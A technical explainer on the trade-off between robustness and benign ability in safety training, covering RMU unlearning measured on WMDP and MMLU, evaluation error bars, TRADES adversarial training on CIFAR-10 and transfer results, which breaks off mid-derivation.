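# The capability-robustness trade-off in safety training: measuring lost benign ability and summarising it in one score

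## What is traded and how it is measured

The capability-robustness trade-off in safety training is the loss of ability on harmless tasks that often comes with making an AI model harder to fool or misuse. It occurs with several kinds of intervention. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs with small alterations meant to cause mistakes. Unlearning removes knowledge that a model already has. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training text. Each intervention has a number that sets its strength, and raising it often makes the model safer but less able on harmless tasks. Some researchers have tried to summarise this trade-off in a single score, such as the ART-score for image classifiers.

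An experiment on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, illustrates the problem. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied to this model an unlearning method they call RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations change a lot on hazardous text but little on ordinary Wikipedia text. The team then tested the model on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25% on average.

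| Test (% correct) | Before RMU | After RMU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 63.7 | 31.2 | −32.5 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) | 44.0 | 28.2 | −15.8 |
| General knowledge (all of MMLU) | 58.1 | 57.1 | −1.0 |
| College biology (MMLU) | 68.1 | 63.2 | −4.9 |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4 | 25.9 | −26.5 |
| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0 | 49.0 | −1.0 |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 65.0 | 45.0 | −20.0 |

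The intervention lowered the model's score by one point across all of MMLU, but by 26.5 points in virology, where the model did no better than random guessing. Whether the loss of benign ability was trivial or severe therefore depends on which harmless tasks one counts.

Benign ability is performance on harmless tasks that a safety intervention should not affect. Robustness is how well a model resists whatever the intervention guards against, so how it is measured depends on the threat. For an image classifier, it may be the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly, and for a chat model, the share of harmful requests that it refuses. For unlearning, it is how little hazardous knowledge the model can still produce, so a drop in Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score counts as a gain. An adjacent domain is a harmless subject that shares knowledge or vocabulary with the restricted one,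 as virology does with bioweapons. The forget set is the material that a model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which it should perform as well as before.

### MMLU and WMDP

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the test behind most of the rows above. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from exam practice papers and similar free sources. Of these, 14,079 are in the test set, with at least 100 for every subject. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 90%, partly by guesswork.

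WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 questions in the same format: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A public exam on actual weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. The public set excludes anything sensitive, including 122 biology questions that were kept private. Zephyr scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions track hazardous knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may be unable to combine what it knows. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses WMDP to measure forgetting and MMLU to measure what the model retains.

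Virology scores are the most informative for biosecurity, but virology is also one of the MMLU subjects with the most faulty questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57 of the virology questions, most often a wrong answer key. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the virology sample, and between 86% and 93% after the faulty questions were removed. Zephyr's 52.4% was therefore close to the test's practical ceiling, and its fall to 25.9% probably understates how much virology knowledge it lost.

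### Not knowing, refusing and reasoning badly

A model can fail a harmless question because it has lost the knowledge, declines to answer, or knows the facts but reasons badly with them. No single test detects all three. Li and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as its answer. A model scored this way cannot refuse, so over-refusal (refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones) can increase greatly without changing its MMLU score. To detect over-refusal, researchers have to let the model write freely and count its refusals.

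The scoring rule also can't distinguish knowledge the model has lost from knowledge it still has but doesn't output. Li and colleagues investigated this for CUT, an earlier version of RMU, by training a linear classifier on half of the biology and cyber questions to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. On the other half, the classifier did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which suggests the knowledge was lost. However, when the team fine-tuned a related model on the text it had unlearned, its score on hacking questions recovered. This could mean that the model learned the material again or that unlearning hadn't fully removed it.

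Reasoning is also a separate ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetical operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. A loss of reasoning ability after safety training is called a safety tax, and measuring it requires problems that take several steps to solve.

Multiple-choice tests can fail to detect even a general collapse in ability. LLMU, another unlearning method in the same experiments, left Zephyr with 44.7% on MMLU, which is poor but well above chance. However, LLMU also reduced Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, where a second model grades open conversation on a ten-point scale, from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. After RMU, Zephyr still scored 7.10 on MT-Bench.

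### Adjacent and distant domains

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tested whether damage generally decreases with distance from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and ran three unlearning methods on two language models. They mainly measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same topic, and least on passages from other topics, where it still rose. They also tested one combination with multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on distant topics.

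The gap between 3.6 and 2.9 is weak evidence that adjacent domains lose more than others. But that check used gradient ascent, which trains the model against the forget set without protecting its other abilities, and which did far more damage everywhere than the other two methods. RMU has a retain term to protect those abilities, and Zephyr's losses under RMU were much more concentrated in adjacent domains. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern within the retain set, where performance fell most on the examples whose internal representations were nearest to the forget set.

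Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested adjacent knowledge with harmless questions written around keywords from the forget set. For example, a text about mixing the ingredients of a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. They report that the unlearned model's answers to 75.2% of these questions received the lowest possible grade, though the original model could answer them. They also trained a separate model to find failures on unrelated subjects, where the figure was 98.7%. That search kept only questions the unlearned model had already failed badly, so 98.7% does not estimate how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. The result does show that such holes exist in models with respectable benchmark scores.

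A harmless question can also be close to a hazardous domain because of the text around it. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes a test that puts material from the hazardous domain before an ordinary MMLU question and measures accuracy on that question.

### Trade-off curves

Many safety interventions train a model on a weighted sum:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The task loss is high when the model does its ordinary work badly, and the safety loss is high when it behaves unsafely. Training adjusts the model to reduce the task loss plus λ times the safety loss. When λ is zero, only the ordinary work matters. As λ grows, a given gain in safety can outweigh more damage to that work.

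RMU puts the weight on the retain loss instead, minimising forget loss + α × retain loss, so a larger α makes the intervention gentler. Dividing by α gives the formula above with λ = 1/α. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, 350 for the larger Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. These values mean little on their own, because the two losses are in different units and their sizes vary between models.

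To trace a trade-off curve, a researcher trains a fresh copy of the same starting model at each of several values of λ, then plots the copies' benign ability against their robustness. Interventions without a weighted loss also yield a curve if the researcher varies another setting, such as a filter threshold or the proportion of safety examples in the training mix. The before-and-after figures for Zephyr give only one trained point on such a curve. If one method is tested at a gentle setting and another at a harsh one, the difference in their results largely reflects the settings. Li and colleagues did search over settings for RMU's predecessor and for its rivals. Even a full sweep of λ can leave gaps in the curve, because minimising a weighted sum cannot reach every possible trade-off.

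### The Pareto front

Take five invented models, with both scores out of 100 and higher better:

| Model | Benign ability | Robustness | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | yes |
| B | 58 | 50 | yes |
| C | 55 | 45 | no, B is better on both |
| D | 50 | 70 | yes |
| E | 50 | 62 | no, D equals it on ability and is more robust |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates, here A, B and D. On these two measures, nobody has a reason to pick C or E. D scores 20 points higher than B on robustness but 8 points lower on benign ability, so which is better depends on what the model is for. If the two measures are combined into a single score, the formula determines which model ranks higher.

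The front also depends on how benign ability is measured, as the results for Zephyr show. If we use the overall MMLU score for benign ability and a low WMDP-Bio score for robustness, RMU dominates all three rival methods that Li and colleagues tried. It no longer dominates any of them if we measure benign ability by MMLU's virology questions alone, and SCRUB, with 40.3% on virology and 43.8% on WMDP-Bio, joins it on the front.

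### What a fair comparison needs

The models being compared must start from the same base. Yi-34B scored 70.6% on MMLU after unlearning with RMU, while an untouched Zephyr scored 58.1%, but that difference has nothing to do with unlearning. RMU lowered Yi-34B's own score by two points, from 72.6%.

Error bars matter most for the small subject tests on which adjacent losses show. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score as

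SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For 65% on 100 questions this is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 56% to 74%.

If MMLU's computer security subject has the minimum of 100 questions, Zephyr's score has a standard error of 4.8 points before unlearning and 5.0 points after, when it is 45%. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of √(4.8² + 5.0²) = 6.9 points. The fall of 20 points is real, but its true size could be from about 6 to 34 points. On the same assumption, the 4.9 points lost in college biology are small enough to be due to chance, and the single point lost in college computer science would be one question. To measure a loss to within two points either way, a researcher would need about 4,800 questions.

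The uncertainty can be reduced with little extra work. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, so one can subtract their scores on each question and compute the standard error of the mean difference. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 6.9 points fall to 4.9. This calculation requires the individual answers, which a table of averages does not contain.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the textbook interval is too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 65 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 55.3% to 73.6%, almost the same as the textbook interval. But near 0% or 100% the textbook formula fails, and it assigns no uncertainty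 to a perfect score.

Testing many subjects for damage produces false positives. With 57 subjects and a 5% threshold, about three will appear to have changed when nothing has, so it helps to name the adjacent subjects in advance. The problem is common in model comparisons. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

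None of these intervals covers variation in the training itself. Training again with another random seed changes such things as the order of the data, and so yields a somewhat different model. RMU also randomly chooses the direction in which it pushes the activations. Measuring this variation requires several runs per setting. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* gives averages over three seeds for one of its benchmarks.

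Researchers should not choose an intervention's strength setting using the same questions on which they report results. If a 100-question test ranked twenty equally good settings with independent errors, the top setting would look about nine points better than it is. MMLU sets aside 1,540 validation questions for such choices, but only about 27 per subject, which gives each subject's score a standard error near ten points. Tuning an intervention to spare virology therefore requires more virology questions than MMLU's validation set provides.

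## Adversarial training of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 93.81% of the test images correctly, but none when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file).

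Researchers write the limit on the change as ε. Some apply it to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm), and others apply it to the combined size of all the changes (the ℓ2 norm). Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy when an attack may alter every test image within this limit.

The goal of adversarial training is

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and θ the network's weights. The loss L is high when the network labels an image badly, and E means the average over images. The inner maximum finds the permitted alteration that raises the loss most for each image, and the outer minimum finds the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a large network, so training alternates between them. For each batch of images, the program takes several small steps that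 raise the loss, keeping the alteration within ε, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. These extra steps typically make training more than ten times slower than ordinary training, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training on the full datasets lowered standard accuracy, and that a larger ε lowered it further. When training images were scarce, the altered images worked as extra training data and improved standard accuracy as well as robustness, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The gain in accuracy shrank and then reversed as they added more images.

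### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a separate weight for robustness. It starts from the robust error, which is the share of images that some permitted alteration causes the model to mislabel:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong, or 100% minus standard accuracy. The boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. No image counts towards both errors, so they add up exactly to the robust error.

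Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error, and vice versa. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because altering any input by at most ε can move it into a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no alteration changes its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

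Training cannot minimise these errors directly. They are counts of right and wrong labels, and a tiny change to the weights usually leaves a count as it was, which gives no hint of which way to go. TRADES therefore puts a smooth loss in place of each:

TRADES loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′))

The network's output is f(x) for the original image and f(x′) for the altered one, and the maximum is over alterations within ε. The first term penalises misclassifying original images. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training has only one term, which compares f(x′) with the correct label. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind bounds how far the robust error exceeds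 the lowest possible natural error. The ten-class version is a practical extension of that result.

The strength setting is 1/λ, which plays the role of λ in the general formula for a weighted loss. Zhang and colleagues traced a trade-off curve by training ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 at ten strength settings. The table gives six of them, and the boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

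| Weight (1/λ) | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

All ten models are on the Pareto front, but at higher weights, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a much larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost. Raising it from 4 to 5 gains only a third of a point for each point lost, and that gain is no larger than the uncertainty the paper gives for the two figures. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

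Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network, WRN-34-10, which had a standard accuracy of 95.29% without a defence. With TRADES at a weight of 1, it scored 88.64% on unaltered images and 49.14% under attack. At a weight of 6, it scored 84.92% and 56.61%. The higher weight added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. An earlier adversarially trained network in the same comparison scored 87.30% and 47.04%, lower on both measures than TRADES at a weight of 1.

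These robust accuracies depend on the attack. Under the C&W attack, the same two networks scored 84.03% at a weight of 1 and 81.24% at a weight of 6, which reverses their order. When an attack rarely succeeds, robust accuracy mostly reflects standard accuracy, which is higher at the lower weight.

### Where RobustBench stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models, dating from 2018 to 2024, that the leaderboard lists for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse, has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model with the same architecture first. The MeanSparse model beats the TRADES network at a weight of 6 by about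 9 points on standard accuracy and 19 on robust accuracy. It is also a much larger network, so the training method doesn't explain the whole gain, but the gain clearly shows that the 2019 front was not a fixed limit.

Robust models still generally score lower than undefended ones. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%, 5.9 points above the most robust one. Some of that difference comes from architecture, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same design. Where an exact match existed, the robust models trailed by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These averages include old and weak defences, so they probably overstate how much accuracy the best current methods lose. One ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than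 its undefended counterpart. But Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from an original training recipe that has since been improved on, so this doesn't show that the model gained robustness without losing accuracy.

Researchers are still trying to narrow the gap. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares a new method with nine others on CIFAR-100 and ranks them by the mean of standard accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

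### An example where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

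With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when y is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when y is −1. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

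A mixture of the two strategies doesn't escape the problem. To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier must sometimes overrule the strong feature when that feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. Suppose its standard accuracy is 99%. Its errors make up 1% of all cases, so it gets at least four fifths of that 5% right by following the weak features. The attacker can take an ordinary case and reverse its weak features. The result looks exactly like a case from the opposite class in which the strong feature happens to be wrong. If all the classifier's errors fall within the 5%, it mislabels four fifths of these altered cases and keeps one fifth of the ordinary 95%, which is 19%. Errors elsewhere would preserve less. In general,

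robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × δ

where p is how often the strong feature is right and δ is the classifier's error rate on unaltered cases. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19.

| Standard accuracy (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 95 | 95 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 99 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 |

More data or a better algorithm would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in real images by training simple linear classifiers on MNIST. When they used only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label, the classifier was robust even without adversarial training. Adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness.

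### Are real image classes far enough apart?

In that example the two classes overlap, because a normal distribution extends without limit. Yang and colleagues asked whether real image classes also overlap. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. If that distance is more than 2ε, no altered image can be within ε of two images from different classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
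|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. In all four datasets, test images were also far enough from training images of other classes.

Yang and colleagues use this separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An alteration smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image stays closest to its own class and keeps the correct label. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual ε.

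The proof assumes that the classifier knows every image that could belong to each class. A real training set is only a sample, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. The separation condition is also easy to satisfy, because two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if they differ a lot in a single pixel. Even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection using a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can find a perfectly accurate classifier for each task, but this doesn't guarantee that any algorithm can find one that is also robust.

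Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They argued that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, current models may rely on fragile features for their accuracy, and robust training would stop them from using those features. Their theorem establishes that a trade-off can be inherent in a task, but not that it is inherent in classifying photographs. Yang and colleagues' measurements are good evidence that overlapping classes do not cause the loss of accuracy on these benchmarks at the usual ε.

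Yang and colleagues attribute much of the loss to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled about 93% of altered training images but only 43.51% of altered test images. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 99.84% on the training set and 83.51% on the test set. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of the training set. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and standard accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. On SVHN, it raised both for every robust method they tried. But with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

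The large gains on RobustBench since 2019 suggest that much of the early loss in clean accuracy came from the methods and models of the time. Even the best robust models are still several points behind undefended ones, and it is not yet known whether better training can close that gap.

### Transfer to other tasks

Standard accuracy measures performance only on the task a model was trained on. Many developers use transfer learning, training a network on ImageNet and then adapting it to a task with less data. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet models on 12 such tasks. They first froze each network and trained only a new final layer. The robust models had higher average accuracy on every task, although the difference was under 0.3 percentage points on three of them. The gains were largest on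 CIFAR-10 (95.50% against 81.29% for ordinary models) and CIFAR-100 (81.16% against 60.08%).

The differences were smaller when the team retrained the whole network. Robust models did better on nine tasks, tied on one and were less than 0.2 points behind on two. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised post-transfer CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.08% to 97.27%. An intervention can therefore reduce performance on the original task and improve it on another, so the choice of benign tasks matters as much here as it did for unlearning.

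These results are for the best ε on each task. Among the values tried, Salman and colleagues found that 3.0 worked best for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, while most other tasks needed values about ten times smaller. They suspected image resolution was the cause, because CIFAR images are tiny and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet model, so they have little fine detail for robust training to discard. When they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the effect of ε was much the same across tasks.

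Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion from 14,400 adapted models. Their robust models learned new tasks faster, especially when there were few training images. One likely reason is that robust models depend more on shapes and less on textures. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the robust model scored 20.1% and the ordinary one 11.4%. After further training on such images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%.

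The type of adversarial training also affects transfer. Utrera and colleagues cite a contrary result by Shafahi and colleagues, whose robust ImageNet model did worse than an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That model was trained against ℓ∞ changes, whereas Utrera and colleagues got their best results with ℓ2 changes. Utrera and colleagues also found that the best ε was smaller for CIFAR tasks than for other tasks. Salman and colleagues found the opposite, although the two teams used different norms and adapted their models differently. Higher accuracy on the new task doesn't guarantee that the adapted model is robust. Shafahi and colleagues found that the more layers they retrained, the less robust the models became.

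Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that the real cause of better transfer is regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely. Adversarial training can act as one such restriction. Their main theorem is

loss on new task ≤ loss on original task + d

where d is the largest difference between the two losses that any permitted feature extractor (the part of the network before its final layer) could produce. Stronger regularisation permits fewer feature extractors, so d can only shrink or stay the same. The loss on the original task may rise, however, so the theorem doesn't guarantee better performance on the new one.

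To separate regularisation from robustness, Xu and colleagues trained networks with various regularisers in place of adversarial training. In the experiments that controlled the size of the final layer's weights, robustness and transfer had a correlation of about −0.9. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to be robust to transfer well, but the measure of transfer exaggerates the effect:

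relative transfer = (new-task accuracy − original-task accuracy) − (the same difference for an ordinary model)

A model can score well on this measure by getting worse at its original task. The architecture that lost 16.88 points on ImageNet and gained 1.19 on CIFAR-10 would score +18.07, nearly all of it from the loss. Poor accuracy on the original task also tends to lower robust accuracy there, which could produce part of the negative correlation. Xu and colleagues do report some cases where simple regularisation gave higher absolute accuracy on the new task than either ordinary or adversarial training. A developer who only wants better transfer may therefore be able to get it from regularisation, with less compute than adversarial training needs.

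## Unlearning hazardous biology and cyber knowledge

In image classification, the limit ε defines exactly which altered inputs a defence has to cover. Unlearning has no such limit, because no clear boundary separates dangerous biology from ordinary virology. How much harmless knowledge a method destroys depends largely on how well it distinguishes the two. The first version of Li and colleagues' WMDP paper describes a method called CUT, and later versions, including that of May 2024, describe a revised method called RMU. Both weigh a forget loss against a retain loss. CUT pushes the model's activations along a direction derived from keywords such as "malware analysis", while RMU uses a random direction.

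### How RMU works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU looks at one chosen layer in two copies of the model, one that it trains and one that it leaves unchanged:

forget loss = average of ‖A_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous texts

retain loss = average of ‖A_new(t) − A_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of harmless texts

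total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A_new(t) and A_old(t) are the activations for token t in the trained and the unchanged copy, and ‖·‖² is a squared distance. u is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed during training, and c sets the target's distance along u. The forget loss is zero when every hazardous token produces the same large, meaningless activations, c·u. Li and colleagues found evidence that enlarging the activations in early layers makes it hard for later layers to process the text. The retain loss is zero when harmless text produces the same activations as before.

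Training alternates between biology and cybersecurity and changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The hazardous biology texts are scientific papers used as sources for the WMDP-Bio questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub by keyword, had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for hacking content, and kept those that scored 9 or more. The model never trains on the WMDP questions, so its lower scores on them must come from what it lost by training on the texts.

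### Which subjects collapsed

The first version of the paper reports these results for CUT on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B:

| Test (% correct) | Zephyr before | Zephyr after CUT | Yi before | Yi after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP-Chem (not unlearned) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
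| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Virology scores fell to about chance in both models. Computer security fell by 13 points in Zephyr and by 38 in Yi-34B, which started with a much higher score. College biology fell very little in Zephyr and somewhat more in Yi-34B. College computer science changed little in Zephyr but fell by 15 points in Yi-34B. If that test has 100 questions, the true loss could be from about 2 to 28 points.

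RMU lowered average MMLU scores less than CUT did. Zephyr lost 1.0 point under RMU and 1.5 under CUT, while Yi-34B lost 2.0 and 3.9. RMU did not clearly preserve more ability in the subjects closest to the unlearned material. Zephyr's virology score fell by 26.5 points under RMU and 29.5 under CUT, while its computer security score fell by 20 and 13, but both differences between the methods are within the noise of such small tests. The two versions are also not strictly comparable, because the first used 4,157 WMDP questions and the later one 3,668, and the unmodified Zephyr's college biology score differs between them (65.3% and 68.1%).

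Li and colleagues also unlearned three ordinary subjects from Zephyr, using textbooks as the forget set, and tested the model on a neighbouring subject each time. Both methods reduced accuracy on the unlearned subjects to between 22% and 29%.

| Subject unlearned | Neighbour tested | Before (%) | After CUT (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3 | 32.4 | 37.0 |
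| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6 | 36.8 | 41.2 |

Jurisprudence lost about half its score, although the experiment was meant to preserve it. The loss in mathematics looks small in points, but RMU removed more than half of the model's original 9.6-point margin over chance. Unlearning can therefore damage related subjects even when the knowledge being removed has nothing to do with weapons. The damage seems to depend on how much the two subjects overlap, and in these tests law and jurisprudence probably overlap more than physics and mathematics do.

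### What the average hides

If two of MMLU's 57 subjects lose 30 points each and the rest lose nothing, the unweighted mean falls by

2 × 30 / 57 = 1.05 points

If every question counts equally, the fall can be even smaller. With two subjects of 100 questions each, the model would answer 60 fewer of the 14,079 questions correctly, a loss of 0.43 points. For scores near 58%, the difference between two independent MMLU results has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this loss would be indistinguishable from noise. A harmonic mean, which the unlearning benchmark TOFU uses for its utility score, would fall by about two points if every subject started at 58%.

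Running the same arithmetic backwards gives an estimate of how widely the damage spread. On an unweighted mean, RMU's 1.0-point loss on Zephyr amounts to 57 points summed over all subjects. Virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science account for 52.4 of them, so the other 53 subjects lost about 0.1 points each on average. Yi-34B's 3.9-point loss under CUT amounts to 222 points. The same four subjects account for 88 of them, so the others lost about 2.5 points each on average. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and may weight subjects by size. Still, Zephyr's loss was almost entirely confined to those four subjects, while Yi-34B lost some ability across subjects generally. The two MMLU averages alone would not have distinguished these cases.

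Local damage matters a great deal to only a few users. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve the unlearned model to the public and give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original. The provider would then have to verify those users' identities and intentions.

### Why the retain set was Wikitext

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, as the retain set for RMU. They had also collected harmless texts close to each hazardous domain. For biology, they sampled papers from across the field and left out those that were in the forget set or matched hazardous keywords. For cybersecurity, they gathered passages on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. They used neither collection for RMU, which worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the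 forget set. They attribute this to the risk of the model relearning what it was supposed to lose.

A simplified calculation suggests why nearby text causes trouble. Suppose a harmless passage and a hazardous one are so similar that the chosen layer represents them identically, with activations A_old. RMU then has to find one new value A that minimises

‖A − c·u‖² + α‖A − A_old‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

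A = (c·u + α·A_old) / (1 + α)

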